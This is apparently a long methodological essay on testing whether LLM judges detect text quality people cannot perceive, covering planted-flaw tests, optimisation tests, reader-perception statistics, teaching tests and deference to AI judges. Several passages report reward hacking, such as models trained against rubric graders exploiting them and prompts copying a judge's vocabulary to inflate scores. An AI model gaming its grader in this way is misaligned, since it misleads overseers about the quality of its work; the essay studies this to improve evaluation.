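Paraphrasing works well in tests with planted errors, because a flawed argument is still flawed in plainer words. It doesn't suit tests of style, because it may remove the quality that the judge detected.

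Judges from other model families can still share a bias. *HoWToBench* (2026) compared five models as judges of Chinese writing. The scores of every pair of models correlated above 0.5, but GLM-4's and GPT-4o's scores correlated very poorly with those of human experts.

Matching perplexity can discard cases of real detection, since the real abstract in the neuroscience test was usually the more predictable one. Researchers could instead use more common words in some of the flawed versions to make them more predictable than the sound ones. A judge that still chose the sound version could not be relying on predictability alone. Controlling predictability this way is easier with planted flaws than with whole stories. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* compared stories from different stages of a model's training, which differed in much more than predictability, and a follow-up experiment could not remove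 that problem.

The same study also shows why a test should include meaningless text. One judge, an early training stage of the model Zephyr, preferred the scrambled words of a story to the story itself 87% of the time, so its preferences between two intact stories would be hard to trust. Christoph Heilig's ornate nonsense is a harder test because it keeps the sentences but removes most of the meaning. Passing such a test is only a minimum requirement, because a judge that rejects nonsense may still be unable to rank two good texts.

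### Raising the score on purpose

In the optimisation test, which is more demanding, a model repeatedly rewrites a text to raise the judge's score, and the experimenter checks whether independently measured quality rises too. Higher scores should at first bring better texts if the judge responds to real quality. If it instead responds to a feature that only correlates with quality, the rewriting will exaggerate that feature and make it easier to see.

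A model could write 256 versions of each inhaler leaflet. The experimenter takes one at random, then the version the judge scores highest among 4, among 16, among 64 and among all 256. Each participant reads one of these five versions and tries to use the inhaler. If mistakes fall as the judge's score rises, the preference is useful as well as accurate. If the score rises and mistakes stay the same or increase, the judge is favoring something that doesn't help people use the inhaler. The experimenter should measure mistakes for all five versions, because choosing from larger pools can improve the text at first and then make it worse.

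Two studies have found that optimising against model judges can improve texts. In one, Guidroz and colleagues revised their simplification prompt 824 times, using model judges to check for readability and for lost or altered information. The final prompt produced the texts that people understood better in the trial. The trial tested only that prompt, so it doesn't show whether an earlier one would have helped people more.

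In *Aligning Autoresearch*, researchers adjusted a model judge's rubrics until expert writing scored higher than a model's, then trained a small model to score higher on those rubrics. In blind comparisons, the researchers preferred the trained model's paper sections to the original model's by 16 to 2, and its story continuations by 19 to 1. These results are unlikely to be luck, but the researchers were judging their own method. They could also see the improvement, so the experiment doesn't show that the model judge detects quality that people can't perceive. Because the method assumes that the expert's text is better, the resulting judge would tend to miss any way in which a model's text is better.

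### Why the score and the quality come apart

Optimising too far against an imperfect judge can make texts worse, an effect called reward over-optimisation. One sign of this, according to Wahi (2026) in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, is that the judge's score rises while independently assessed performance falls. A score can also rise without any change in quality. In one case Wahi describes, a revised prompt copied a judge's preferred vocabulary, and the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

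Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of the effect. Human ratings were too expensive, so a large reward model supplied the "gold" scores that stood for true quality. The researchers trained smaller reward models, the proxies, to imitate its choices. A language model then wrote n answers to each question, and a proxy picked the one it scored highest. As n grew, the gold score of the chosen answers rose and later fell. It followed the formula

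R = d(α − βd)

where R is the gain in the gold score and d measures how far the chosen answers differ from the model's usual ones. For this method, d² = log n − (n − 1)/n. The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and the gain is largest when d = α/(2β).

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1.0 when the proxy chooses among about 150 answers, then falls to 0.95 with 1,000 answers and 0.66 with 60,000. The proxy still contains real information about quality, since choosing by its score beats choosing at random in all three cases. An eventual decline in an optimisation test therefore doesn't prove that a judge's preference was worthless. It would be much stronger evidence against the claim if choosing by the judge's preference never improved the texts, even at the start.

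Random errors in the proxy would not usually explain the decline in the gold score. If the errors are normally distributed and independent of quality, the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy's score but keeps rising. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must have some other form. Strong selection may well find unusual answers that the proxy badly overrates.

The amount of training data limits how far optimisation can help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

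√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K, like Gao and colleagues' d², measures how far the optimised texts move from the model's usual ones. Once K exceeds log M, more optimisation brings no further benefit and may do harm. More data helps slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the maximum gain by only about 41%. The formula fitted their experiments closely, but they too used a large reward model as the standard of quality.

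A model can learn to exploit its grader even when the grader follows a detailed rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, with another model grading each answer against a list of criteria. The study then had three stronger judges check the criteria that the grader newly marked as met. With a weak grader, the share that all three judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training on medical questions. With a strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

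Even with the strong grader, the answers seem to have become worse overall. The three judges preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less concise, less relevant and less factually correct. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, so adding material was an easy way to raise the score. However, this evidence comes from model judgments that disagree with each other, and human readers might have valued the extra detail. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a similar rise and decline when researchers tested models trained with rubrics on tasks unlike those in training.

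Under optimisation, a judge's accuracy matters most among the best texts. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues this for reward models, on the grounds that optimisation concentrates on the highest-scoring answers. A judge that easily separates good essays from poor ones may still choose badly between two excellent essays. Tests with planted flaws should therefore start from very good texts and include small flaws.

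### Which standards each design can serve

The designs suit different standards of quality, and each leaves something uncertain.

| Standard | Most suitable design | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Planted differences | How much the flaw matters to the text as a whole |
| Later success | Registered predictions | How much success depends on things outside the text |
| Effects on readers | Randomised reader trials | Whether the measured effect is the one that matters |
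| Usefulness to machine readers | Registered predictions of a second model's performance | Whether the text is any better for people |
| Expert taste | Planted differences that experts have agreed are faults | Whether the experts are right |

Quality is hardest to test when it is purely a matter of taste. If a poem is good only because of how readers respond to it, an experimenter has no separate fact to check a model's preference against. Studies such as *Beyond Correctness* therefore use human preferences as the standard.

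Planting a difference in taste is also difficult because people can't fully state what they like. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) compared models limited to explicit criteria with an unrestricted model. It measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen successful text above an unsuccessful one. The best model with explicit criteria scored 0.14 lower than the unrestricted model when predicting which creative writing received more upvotes, and 0.08 lower when predicting which papers reviewers accepted. An experimenter can damage only the qualities that someone can describe or demonstrate, and these seem to explain less of what makes creative writing popular than of what gets papers accepted.

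A later-outcome test could still address some questions of taste. If readers have no preference between two poems on the first day, a judge could predict which one they will prefer after a month of rereading both. A correct prediction would show that the judge recognised a merit before the readers did, although they too could perceive it by the end of the month. If no reader ever came to prefer the poem, under any conditions, it is hard to say what would make the judge's preference correct as a matter of taste.

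## How can one show that people cannot perceive the difference?

Showing that a model reliably picks the better text by an independent standard supports only part of the claim. In the invented results for flawed arguments, the judge was right 64% of the time about a one-point overstatement, and readers were right 50% of the time. But those readers had no practice or hints. To conclude that people can't perceive the flaw, an experimenter has to give them every fair chance to find it and then show that their accuracy stays very close to 50%.

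### A fair test for readers

The readers should answer the same question as the judge, about the same pairs, with the order of the texts randomised. The test becomes more generous as it goes on:

1. Readers must choose one text, without the option of "no preference".
2. Each right answer earns money. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), Ludwig and Mullainathan had people guess which of two defendants a judge had jailed. They paid three dollars for 50 pairs and five cents more for each right guess, so a perfect score would have raised the payment by 83%.
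3. Readers have as long as they want and may reread and take notes. Someone supervises them, because a reader who secretly asks a chatbot is no longer a human reader.
4. Specialists in the subject take the test as well as lay readers, and the experimenter reports their results separately.
5. Readers then practise on other pairs and find out after each choice whether it was right. Feedback helped the Czech readers who were trying to identify human writing, and it might help here.
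6. The experimenter counts the majority vote on each pair, in case the group perceives something that its members can't.
7. Finally, readers learn what kind of difference to look for and judge new pairs.

Some pairs should again contain an obvious flaw, such as a four-point overstatement, to check that readers understand the task and are trying.

For the argument about school start times, the final hint might be "compare the claimed effect with the change in the neighbouring schools". Most readers would then find even the one-point flaw by subtraction, which would show that they were able to perceive it but had overlooked it. Readers might still not notice a difference in rhythm between two paragraphs, even after such a hint.

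### Why a score at chance doesn't prove inability

Psychologists who study unconscious learning have faced the same problem for decades. In one common experiment, people search for a letter T among many Ls, and some of the arrangements repeat. People become faster at finding the T in the repeated arrangements. Researchers then ask them to identify the arrangements they have seen before. If they do no better than chance, the researchers conclude that the learning was unconscious.

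Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2015), in *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*, reviewed 73 studies of this kind. People scored significantly above chance in 21.5% of the statistical tests, whereas only about 5% of the tests should have been significant if nobody had been aware of anything. When the researchers pooled the tests that reported enough detail, they found a small but clear average effect (0.31 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.37). An effect of 0.16 remained after they removed every test that was significant by itself.

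Most of the original tests were too small. In one experiment that Vadillo and colleagues cite, recognition was significantly above chance over 96 trials but not over 24. *Regressive research*, a paper on the study of unconscious mental processes, reports that Vadillo and colleagues also found the average power of these tests to be about 0.2. Power is the probability that a test detects an effect that exists, so a typical test would have missed the effect about four times out of five.

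Some researchers try to solve the problem by keeping only the participants who scored poorly on a test of awareness. *Learning to suppress a distractor may not be unconscious* argues that such tests are unreliable, and that many people classed as "unaware" therefore probably have some of the knowledge. For example, a reader who can pick the better text 60% of the time has about a one in four chance of getting 10 or fewer right out of 20. An experimenter who kept only the low scorers could therefore include readers who can perceive the difference but were unlucky on the test.

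A group's average can also be close to chance even if some people in it perceive the difference. Lublinsky, Yaron and colleagues (2026) recommend two complementary tests in *Increasing power for detecting awareness*. The first checks whether the group's average is higher than guessing would produce. The second, a chi-squared test, checks whether individual scores are further from 50%, in either direction, than guessing would produce.

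In the earlier example, half of the readers score 65 out of 100 and the rest score 35. The first test finds nothing, because the average is 50. Scores from guessing have a standard deviation of 5, so each of these readers is three standard deviations from 50. The second test squares that distance, which gives 9 per reader and 180 for a group of 20. Guessing would give a total of about 20, and a total above 31 only 5% of the time, so the second test shows clearly that these readers aren't guessing.

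Lublinsky and colleagues reanalysed 79 effects from 15 papers on unconscious processing and found cases in which their tests detected awareness that the usual tests had missed. Their approach needs care with texts because readers who can't perceive the planned difference may still share an irrelevant preference, such as for shorter opening sentences. They will then tend to be right or wrong about the same pairs, and a test that treats their choices as independent can wrongly indicate perception.

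### How many judgments are enough?

To have an 80% chance of detecting that readers are right with probability p, at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs about

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

independent judgments. That is about 195 for an accuracy of 60% and 780 for 55%. Halving the distance from chance roughly quadruples the number.

A failure to reach significance with 195 judgments doesn't show that readers are guessing. If exactly half of the judgments are right, the 95% confidence interval still runs from 43% to 57%. To show that readers are close to chance, the experimenter needs an equivalence test, which starts from a margin fixed in advance. With a margin of 2.5 points, the test succeeds only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between 47.5% and 52.5%. If readers really are guessing, an 80% chance of success requires

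n = [(1.645 + 1.282) × 0.5 / 0.025]²

or about 3,400 independent judgments.

People whose accuracy falls within the margin may still have some ability to perceive the difference. Ludwig and Mullainathan's participants picked the jailed defendant 51.4% of the time, which was reliably better than guessing but within 2.5 points of it. Detecting an ability that weak with 80% power takes about 10,000 judgments. A finite experiment can only show that any remaining ability is smaller than some stated amount, not that accuracy is exactly 50%.

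Small individual abilities matter because a majority vote can combine them. If 101 independent readers are each right 52.5% of the time, their majority vote is right about 69% of the time, more often than the judge in the invented example. An equivalence test on individual readers therefore doesn't show what a crowd can do, so the experimenter has to test the vote directly. Each pair gives only one majority vote, so detecting a vote that is right 60% of the time takes about 195 pairs, however many people read them.

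These figures assume that every judgment comes from a different reader and concerns a different pair. In practice, readers judge many pairs, and many readers judge each pair. The required number must then be multiplied by about

1 + (m − 1)ρ₁ + (k − 1)ρ₂

where m is the number of pairs each reader judges, k is the number of readers per pair, ρ₁ is the correlation between one reader's judgments and ρ₂ is the correlation between different readers' judgments of the same pair.

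Suppose that ρ₁ is 0.01 and ρ₂ is 0.05. If 68 people read the same 50 pairs, they produce 3,400 judgments, but the multiplier is 4.84, so these are equivalent to only about 700 independent ones. Even with unlimited readers, having only 50 pairs would leave a margin of about 2.6 points, which is more than 2.5. If instead 10 people read each pair and each person still reads 50 pairs, the multiplier falls to 1.94.

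| Aim, with 80% power | Independent judgments | With 50 pairs per reader and 10 readers per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Detect 60% accuracy | 195 | 380 |
| Detect 55% accuracy | 780 | 1,500 |
| Show accuracy within 2.5 points of chance | 3,400 | 6,600 |

The last figure means about 132 readers and 660 pairs. Making 660 pairs with planted flaws would be laborious but possible, whereas few fields have that many pairs of texts whose later success is known.

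### The teaching test

If readers stay at chance, the experimenter can try to find out what the model responds to and teach it to them. A teaching test has four steps:

1. Describe what the model seems to respond to, in words or with examples.
2. Measure readers' accuracy on pairs for which an independent standard gives the better text.
3. Teach half of the readers, and give the other half the same examples and the same amount of practice without the explanation.
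4. Test both groups on new pairs.

The comparison group matters because readers may improve through practice alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls a machine learner "ultra-strong" if it can teach people what it has found well enough to improve their performance. It describes an experiment by Muggleton and colleagues (2018) in which people could not reliably work out a rule from examples alone, but could apply it to new cases after seeing the definition a program had learned.

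In the last step, the experimenter should record two scores, one for choosing the better text and one for predicting the model's choice. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes the second kind of score to measure whether a person understands a model's notion of a good response. In its example, the model teaches someone that it favors flowery language, and the person then tries to predict its verdicts on new responses. Someone could learn this lesson completely without becoming a better judge of writing, so only the first score can show whether the lesson was about quality.

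One complete teaching test outside writing used retinal photographs. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* cites evidence that eye doctors can't tell a patient's sex from such photographs better than chance. Other researchers used a neural network to suggest 14 possible differences between male and female eyes, and five of them held up in two further sets of photographs. They then taught the new features to 26 eye doctors, whose scores started at chance and improved significantly. The doctors had therefore scored at chance because they didn't know what to look for, not because they were unable to see it.

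### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero found

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) taught chess grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched the program's internal activity for patterns associated with particular plans. They kept the patterns that contained information absent from human games and that another network could learn from examples. They then chose chess positions to illustrate each pattern.

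Four grandmasters first chose moves in a set of positions. They then saw the same positions with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated, and finally chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same ideas. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. Each grandmaster saw 36 or 48 positions in total, or 12 or 16 per stage.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Positions per stage |
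|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

In one position, a grandmaster made the natural move and put a bishop on a good square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, to attack the opponent's side and provoke a pawn into advancing, and then withdrew it to the same good square. The pawn's advance left a weakness near the opponent's king. The grandmaster called the idea clever after seeing it. In positions that used this idea, the grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in none out of four before the lesson and two out of four afterwards.

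Together, the grandmasters found about 13 correct moves out of 52 before the lesson and 24 out of 52 after it. If all the positions were equally hard, luck would produce a gain that large less than 5% of the time. But the later positions may have been easier, and there was no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's calculations, so the lesson may not explain the whole gain. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty and quality of the positions varied. They also describe a grandmaster who apparently did not learn one of the ideas, finding AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missing it in a new position afterwards.

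The scores measure how well the grandmasters predicted AlphaZero's moves. In chess, matching those moves is reasonable evidence of good play, because AlphaZero's results against opponents show its strength. An LLM judge has no comparable results to show that it judges essays well, so a teaching test with essays would also need an outside standard of quality.

### Turning a model's sensitivity into a hypothesis

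Before anyone can teach what a model responds to, someone has to put it into words. Ludwig and Mullainathan developed a way to do this using mug shots from a North Carolina county. They trained an algorithm to predict from the photograph alone whether a judge would keep the person in jail before trial. It predicted the decisions much better than people did, but its predictions came with no explanation.

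The researchers then used the algorithm to alter artificial faces. Each pair showed two versions of nearly the same face, one with a higher predicted chance of jail than the other. They paid 54 people to guess which version had the higher predicted risk and gave them feedback. At first, these people did barely better than chance, but their accuracy reached 67% after 30 pairs. Other participants, who got feedback on pairs of real photographs, had guessed correctly 51.4% of the time. Real photographs differ in many irrelevant ways.

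The researchers asked the 54 people what differed between the faces, and nearly 40% mentioned how well-groomed the person looked. They left this step to outsiders to avoid reading their own ideas into the pictures. They then had 343 other people rate the real photographs for grooming, and the algorithm predicted a lower risk of jail for better-groomed defendants. When they repeated the process with grooming held constant, they found that a heavier face was also associated with release. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known about either association.

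These features influence the algorithm's predictions, but they are not merits of the defendants. The algorithm learned to predict judges' decisions, and the researchers tentatively conclude that the information it found in faces reflects judges' errors. Grooming accounted for only about 2.5% of the variation in its predictions, so a feature that people can name may be a small part of what a model uses.

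The same approach could work with writing. A program could rewrite a paragraph in small steps to raise an LLM judge's score while keeping the facts the same. Readers would guess which version scored higher, learn whether they were right, and describe what had changed. Other readers would then rate ordinary paragraphs for the feature the first group described. This last step is essential because a rewrite might raise the score through an oddity that never appears in ordinary writing.

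### Finding features with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can suggest such features without rewriting anything. Language models represent a text as a long list of numbers, and the autoencoder learns to rebuild that list from a small number of active features. Each feature tends to correspond to one recognisable concept. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes how Movva and colleagues (2025) use this to generate hypotheses:

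1. The autoencoder lists which features are active in each text.
2. A statistical model selects the features that best predict an outcome, such as clicks or a judge's choice.
3. A language model compares texts in which a selected feature is strongly active with texts in which it is absent, and describes the difference in a sentence.

The result is a claim that people can test, for example that headlines with a certain concept attract more readers. In a comparison of chatbots, *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that Grok-4 explicitly asked for more context or details more often than GPT-5, by 45.6 points. Other hypotheses in the study concerned corrupted characters and the marks that set off computer code. If the method were applied to an LLM judge, some of the features would therefore probably be shortcuts. The second step can control for known differences, such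 as length, so that it doesn't select features that merely stand in for them.

A description of a feature can sound convincing and still be wrong. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains a common check, in which a language model receives only the description and predicts where in a new text the feature will be active. The closer its predictions are to the real activity, the more faithful the description. This check shows that a model can use the description, but a teaching test is still needed to find out whether people can.

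Even an accurate description of what wins doesn't show that it is a merit. *Position* (2025), which recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts, reports that researchers applied them to records of human preferences between chatbot responses and found that toxic responses often won.

### Critiques that help readers find flaws

A model can also point to a specific fault in a text, which the reader can then check. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to criticise short summaries of stories and articles. One summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game.

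People who received the model's critiques of summaries found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. Some of the summaries were deliberately misleading, and readers with critiques also found the flaws planted in these 50% more often. The planted flaws are the better evidence because the writers had recorded them before the readers began.

The model had to produce a critique even when a summary was faultless, so some of its objections were bound to be wrong. The researchers had people label whether each critique pointed out a legitimate shortcoming. This works when they can check the objection against the original story. It would work less well for an objection such as "the ending lacks depth", because a persuasive critique could convince the labelers as easily as the people it is meant to help.

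Critiques may lead readers to object to more sound texts as well as more flawed ones, without making them better at telling the two apart. Suppose that readers working alone object to 50 of 100 flawed summaries and 15 of 100 sound ones, which gives a d′, a measure of this ability, of 1.04. With critiques, they object to 75 of the flawed summaries and 40 of the sound ones, and their d′ falls to 0.93. An experiment should therefore include sound texts, and it should give some readers plausible but false critiques to measure how easily they are persuaded.

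A model's critique may also leave out part of what the model detected. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models recognised flawed answers with how well they explained the flaws. They found no clear sign that the gap between the two was smaller in larger models, which suggests that models can have relevant knowledge that they don't put into words. A poor explanation is therefore weak evidence that the model's verdict was wrong.

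### What each pattern of results would mean

If an attempt to teach people to perceive a difference fails, the teaching may have been poor or the difference may be one that people can't learn. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) gives the example of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can. Its discoveries have not yet led to new human intuitions about proteins, but its predictions are still accurate. Researchers can use an independent standard to confirm that a model succeeds even if nobody learns to do the same. If they have no such standard, teaching people to perceive a difference doesn't show that it is a difference in quality.

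In the table, "at chance" means that readers' accuracy was equivalent to guessing in an equivalence test. Where no independent standard exists, it means that readers chose the same text as the model about half the time.

| Model, by an independent standard | Readers before teaching | Readers after teaching | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the better text | At chance | At chance | The model detects quality that these readers can't perceive, even with this teaching |
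| Picks the better text | At chance | Pick the better text | The model detected quality that readers had missed but can learn to perceive |
| Picks the better text | Above chance but less accurate than the model | Closer to the model | The model is more sensitive to quality that readers already perceive weakly |
| Picks the better text | Not significantly above chance, with few judgments | Not tested | The model detects quality; what readers can perceive is unknown |
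| At chance, but its choices are consistent | At chance | Predict the model's choices but not the better text | The model responds to something other than this kind of quality, and readers have learned what it is |
| At chance | Pick the better text | Not needed | Readers perceive quality that the model misses |
| No standard available | At chance | Predict the model's choices | Readers have learned what the model responds to, which may or may not be quality |
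| No standard available | At chance | At chance | The model may detect hidden quality or have an arbitrary preference |

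## Would a positive finding make model preferences legitimate?

In the strongest possible result in the last table, an LLM judge picks the better text and readers stay at chance even after teaching. Calling the judge's preference legitimate could then mean three things. The preference may be good evidence of quality. An institution may be entitled to act on it, for example by turning down a job applicant. Or it may count for the model's own sake, as a patient's wishes count even when the doctor knows more. The experiment bears directly only on whether the preference is evidence.

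### Hume's good judges

Sancho's kinsmen could taste traces of leather and iron in wine, an ability Hume calls delicacy. He thinks a good judge also needs practice in the particular art, experience comparing better and worse works, freedom from prejudice, and the good sense to see how the parts of a work serve its purpose.

Language models meet these requirements unevenly. They have processed more text than any critic could read, though the text rarely came with a record of its quality. They fall short most clearly on prejudice. Chae and colleagues found that model judges rated a selection higher when it was labeled as their own. Hume also warns that "florid and superficial" beauty pleases at first but soon loses its appeal, and advises reading a work more than once. OpenAI's models rated Heilig's ornate nonsense highly even with reasoning turned on, so extra deliberation did not correct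 their judgment as a second reading is supposed to correct a critic's.

Hume argues that who counts as a good judge is a question of fact, to be settled by evidence and argument, so a model could qualify on its record. Critics accuse him of circularity because he defines good art as what true judges approve, and true judges as those who can recognise good art. Windsor (2023) replies in *Not Circular* that Hume has a way to identify good art that doesn't depend on the judges' verdict. Hume's essay mentions one sign of merit that no panel of judges controls, which is admiration that outlasts fashion. Homer, for example, was admired in Athens and, two thousand years later, in Paris. The charge of circularity also applies to a model whose only credential is agreement with other models. Testing the model against an outcome label or a planted flaw answers that charge.

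*Artificial Aesthetics* (2026) suggests that training on human ratings already pools the verdicts of many true judges, on the presumption that the raters are experts. The argument depends mostly on that presumption. Hume thought true judges were rare, and pooling the choices of people who lack their qualities gives popular taste. General and trained readers can prefer different texts, so models trained on each group's ratings would learn different standards.

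Even Hume accepted that some differences in taste have no right answer. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being wrong at any age. If a model favours concise prose and a reader favours rich prose, and neither kind does better by any independent standard, the model's preference gives the reader no reason to change their mind.

### When to defer to a judge with a good record

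Suppose an insurance company asks job applicants to write a reply to an angry customer. For two years it hires without using these replies and records how well each new employee handles complaints. It then tests whether an LLM judge and recruiters can tell, from the replies alone, which of two employees handled complaints better. The LLM judge is right 70% of the time, and the recruiters are right 60% of the time.

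Philosophers call a source an epistemic authority for someone if it is in a much better position than they are to know about some subject. Preemptionism is the view that people should replace their own reasons with the authority's verdict. Preemptionists argue that if the authority is right more often than they are, mixing in their own opinion can only make them less accurate.

The insurance example partly supports this. If the judge's errors are independent of the recruiters', the two disagree on 46% of pairs, and the judge is right in 61% of those. A company that knows only the two verdicts should therefore always follow the judge. It can still use the recruiters' verdict to decide how confident to be, because the judge is right 78% of the time when the two agree.

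Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks preemptionism is especially risky with AI systems. Their success leads users to assume that they have already considered everything, and they don't hesitate or show doubt when they are wrong. A user who gives up their own reasons for an unexplained verdict also ends up with no reasons at all. Lange proposes that people treat the verdict as one strong reason among others. They should defer by default, but withhold or reconsider deference in four cases:

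1. The question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system.
2. There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
3. A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
4. The user has independent evidence that the system probably did not consider.

A recruiter who knows that the upload form cut off an applicant's last paragraph has a good reason to set the judge's verdict aside, however accurate the judge usually is.

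Hidden quality weakens these safeguards. If recruiters can't detect a feature better than chance, they can't notice when the judge is wrong about it in a particular reply, and no human expert is reliable enough to contradict the judge. The company has to rely on the judge's record, so it must keep that record up to date. One way is to hire a small random share of applicants regardless of the judge's preferences, so that the company learns how applicants it would otherwise have rejected perform.

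The judge's record comes from replies to customers, so it also doesn't show that the judge can assess engineers' reports or short stories. The record applies only to the model version and prompt that were tested, and an update to the model requires a new test.

The applicants can also change what they write. Suppose the judge relies on a feature that appears in 70% of the better employees' replies and 30% of the worse employees' replies, and guesses when both replies or neither have it. The judge will be right 70% of the time. If half of the applicants who would have left the feature out now add it, the shares rise to 85% and 65%, and the judge's accuracy falls to 60%, the same as the recruiters'. If everyone adds it, the judge's accuracy falls to 50%, the same as chance.

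Applicants can exploit the feature without knowing what it is, by having a model write fifty replies and sending the one that a similar judge scores highest. This is reward over-optimisation by the people being assessed. Once they start doing this, the judge's past record is no longer a reason to defer to it, because that record came from replies that nobody had written for the judge.

Lange expects few current AI systems to qualify as authorities. He requires at least sustained accuracy in the domain, ongoing reliability checks, and a way for users to tell when one of the exceptions applies. Some medical imaging systems come close, because they do a narrow task, have been clinically validated, and let doctors question odd results. Most LLM judges have no comparable record.

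Other philosophers object to calling any AI system an expert. In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), Ferrario, Termine and Facchini argue that high accuracy doesn't give a system genuine expertise. According to *New Publication*, a notice from the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine in Zurich, they allow AI at most a weak authority in certain contexts. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) bases trust in machines on their design and calibration, but notes that many people rely on a calculator rather than their own arithmetic. The insurance company could accept all of this and still use the judge as it would a calculator. The objection matters more when something goes wrong, because the judge, like a calculator, can't take responsibility for its answer.

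Deference is more controversial in judging whether a text is beautiful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024) traces the dispute to Kant, who held that a hundred voices praising a poem can't force someone to find it beautiful. Pessimists about aesthetic testimony say nobody can legitimately judge a work beautiful on another person's word, and many of them require first-hand experience of the work. Optimists say relying on another person's word is legitimate under certain conditions.

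When a model chooses between two poems without giving reasons, its choice is the kind of testimony this dispute is about. Even a pessimist can treat the choice as a prompt to reread the chosen poem, though rereading won't help someone who can't perceive its merit. An editor could also publish the poem because the model is good at predicting what readers will admire a year from now, without claiming to know that the poem is beautiful.

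### The case for an accurate judge that nobody can explain

Suppose the insurance company has 400 posts and two applicants for each. The judge would pick the better applicant for 280 posts, and the recruiters would do so for 240. If the better applicant has a claim to the job, using the recruiters wrongs 40 more people. Customers also get worse service. The company would need a strong reason to accept these harms merely because it can't explain the judge's choices.

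Recruiters can't fully explain their choices either, and the reasons they give may not be the real ones. Medicine often works without explanations too. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood how it worked, and lithium is still a standard treatment for unstable moods although its mechanism remains uncertain. These drugs were justified by evidence that they helped. But plausible explanations have supported harmful treatments, such as the routine removal of far more tissue than necessary from patients with breast cancer. On this view, testing the judge carefully matters more than having a convincing explanation of its verdicts.

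The argument is strongest when the decision concerns only texts. A hospital choosing between two inhaler leaflets can't be unfair to a leaflet, and patients benefit if the judge picks the one that leads to fewer mistakes. An explanation of why that leaflet works better would be of scientific interest, but the lack of one gives the hospital little reason to use the other leaflet.

### What the company owes to applicants

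In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue that decisions about people are different because decision-makers owe those people due consideration. This duty requires procedures that respond properly to people's moral claims. A judge who decides on bail by tossing a coin violates it even if she openly admits how she decided. The argument doesn't rely on a general duty to explain decisions. Lenders in the United States must tell people which features of an application contributed most to its refusal, but employers have no such legal duty and arguably no moral one.

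A more accurate procedure generally does better by this standard, so the duty partly supports the LLM judge. But overall accuracy can hide which applicants the errors affect. Suppose that in 80 of the 400 pairs the better applicant learned English as an adult. The judge might be right in 40 of those pairs and in 240 of the other 320, which is still 280 in total. If the recruiters are right 60% of the time with both groups, they would be right in 48 of the 80 pairs. The judge would then make 40 more correct decisions than the recruiters overall, but eight fewer in the pairs where the better applicant learned English as an adult.

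The company could discover this by checking accuracy separately for each group, without understanding the judge. Such a check would miss some faults. Grant and colleagues imagine a system for predicting reoffending that rates anyone named Aloysius as extremely dangerous. The name is so rare that the rule hardly affects the system's accuracy, but it is unfair to anyone with the name. An employer who doesn't know what rules a judge applies can't rule out a similar rule about an unusual phrase or spelling.

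The employer may also have no right to use some accurate information. Grant and colleagues compare this to using evidence from an illegal wiretap, which is unfair even against a guilty defendant. Just as the retina networks detected a patient's sex, a model judge might pick up signs of age, illness or pregnancy in an applicant's prose. If those signs predicted attendance at work, using them would make the judge's record look better. People could test for the characteristics they had thought of and recorded, but they couldn't be sure they had covered everything.

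An applicant contesting a rejection needs to know what counted against them, check whether it is true of their reply, and argue about whether it matters for the job. They can do this if the judge noticed a wrong refund figure that the recruiters overlooked, because anyone can see the mistake once somebody points it out. But if people can't perceive the feature even after the best available teaching, the applicant can do none of these things. Finding such a feature would be the most impressive result about a model's perception, but also the hardest for an institution to act on fairly. A successful teaching test would help because people could then discuss a feature that had been hidden from them.

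Human review, the usual remedy, works poorly here if the reviewer only rereads the text. When the judge and the recruiters disagree, the recruiters are right 39% of the time, so a recruiter who overturned the judge would usually make the decision worse. An appeal would help more if it included another kind of evidence, such as a day's trial in the job.

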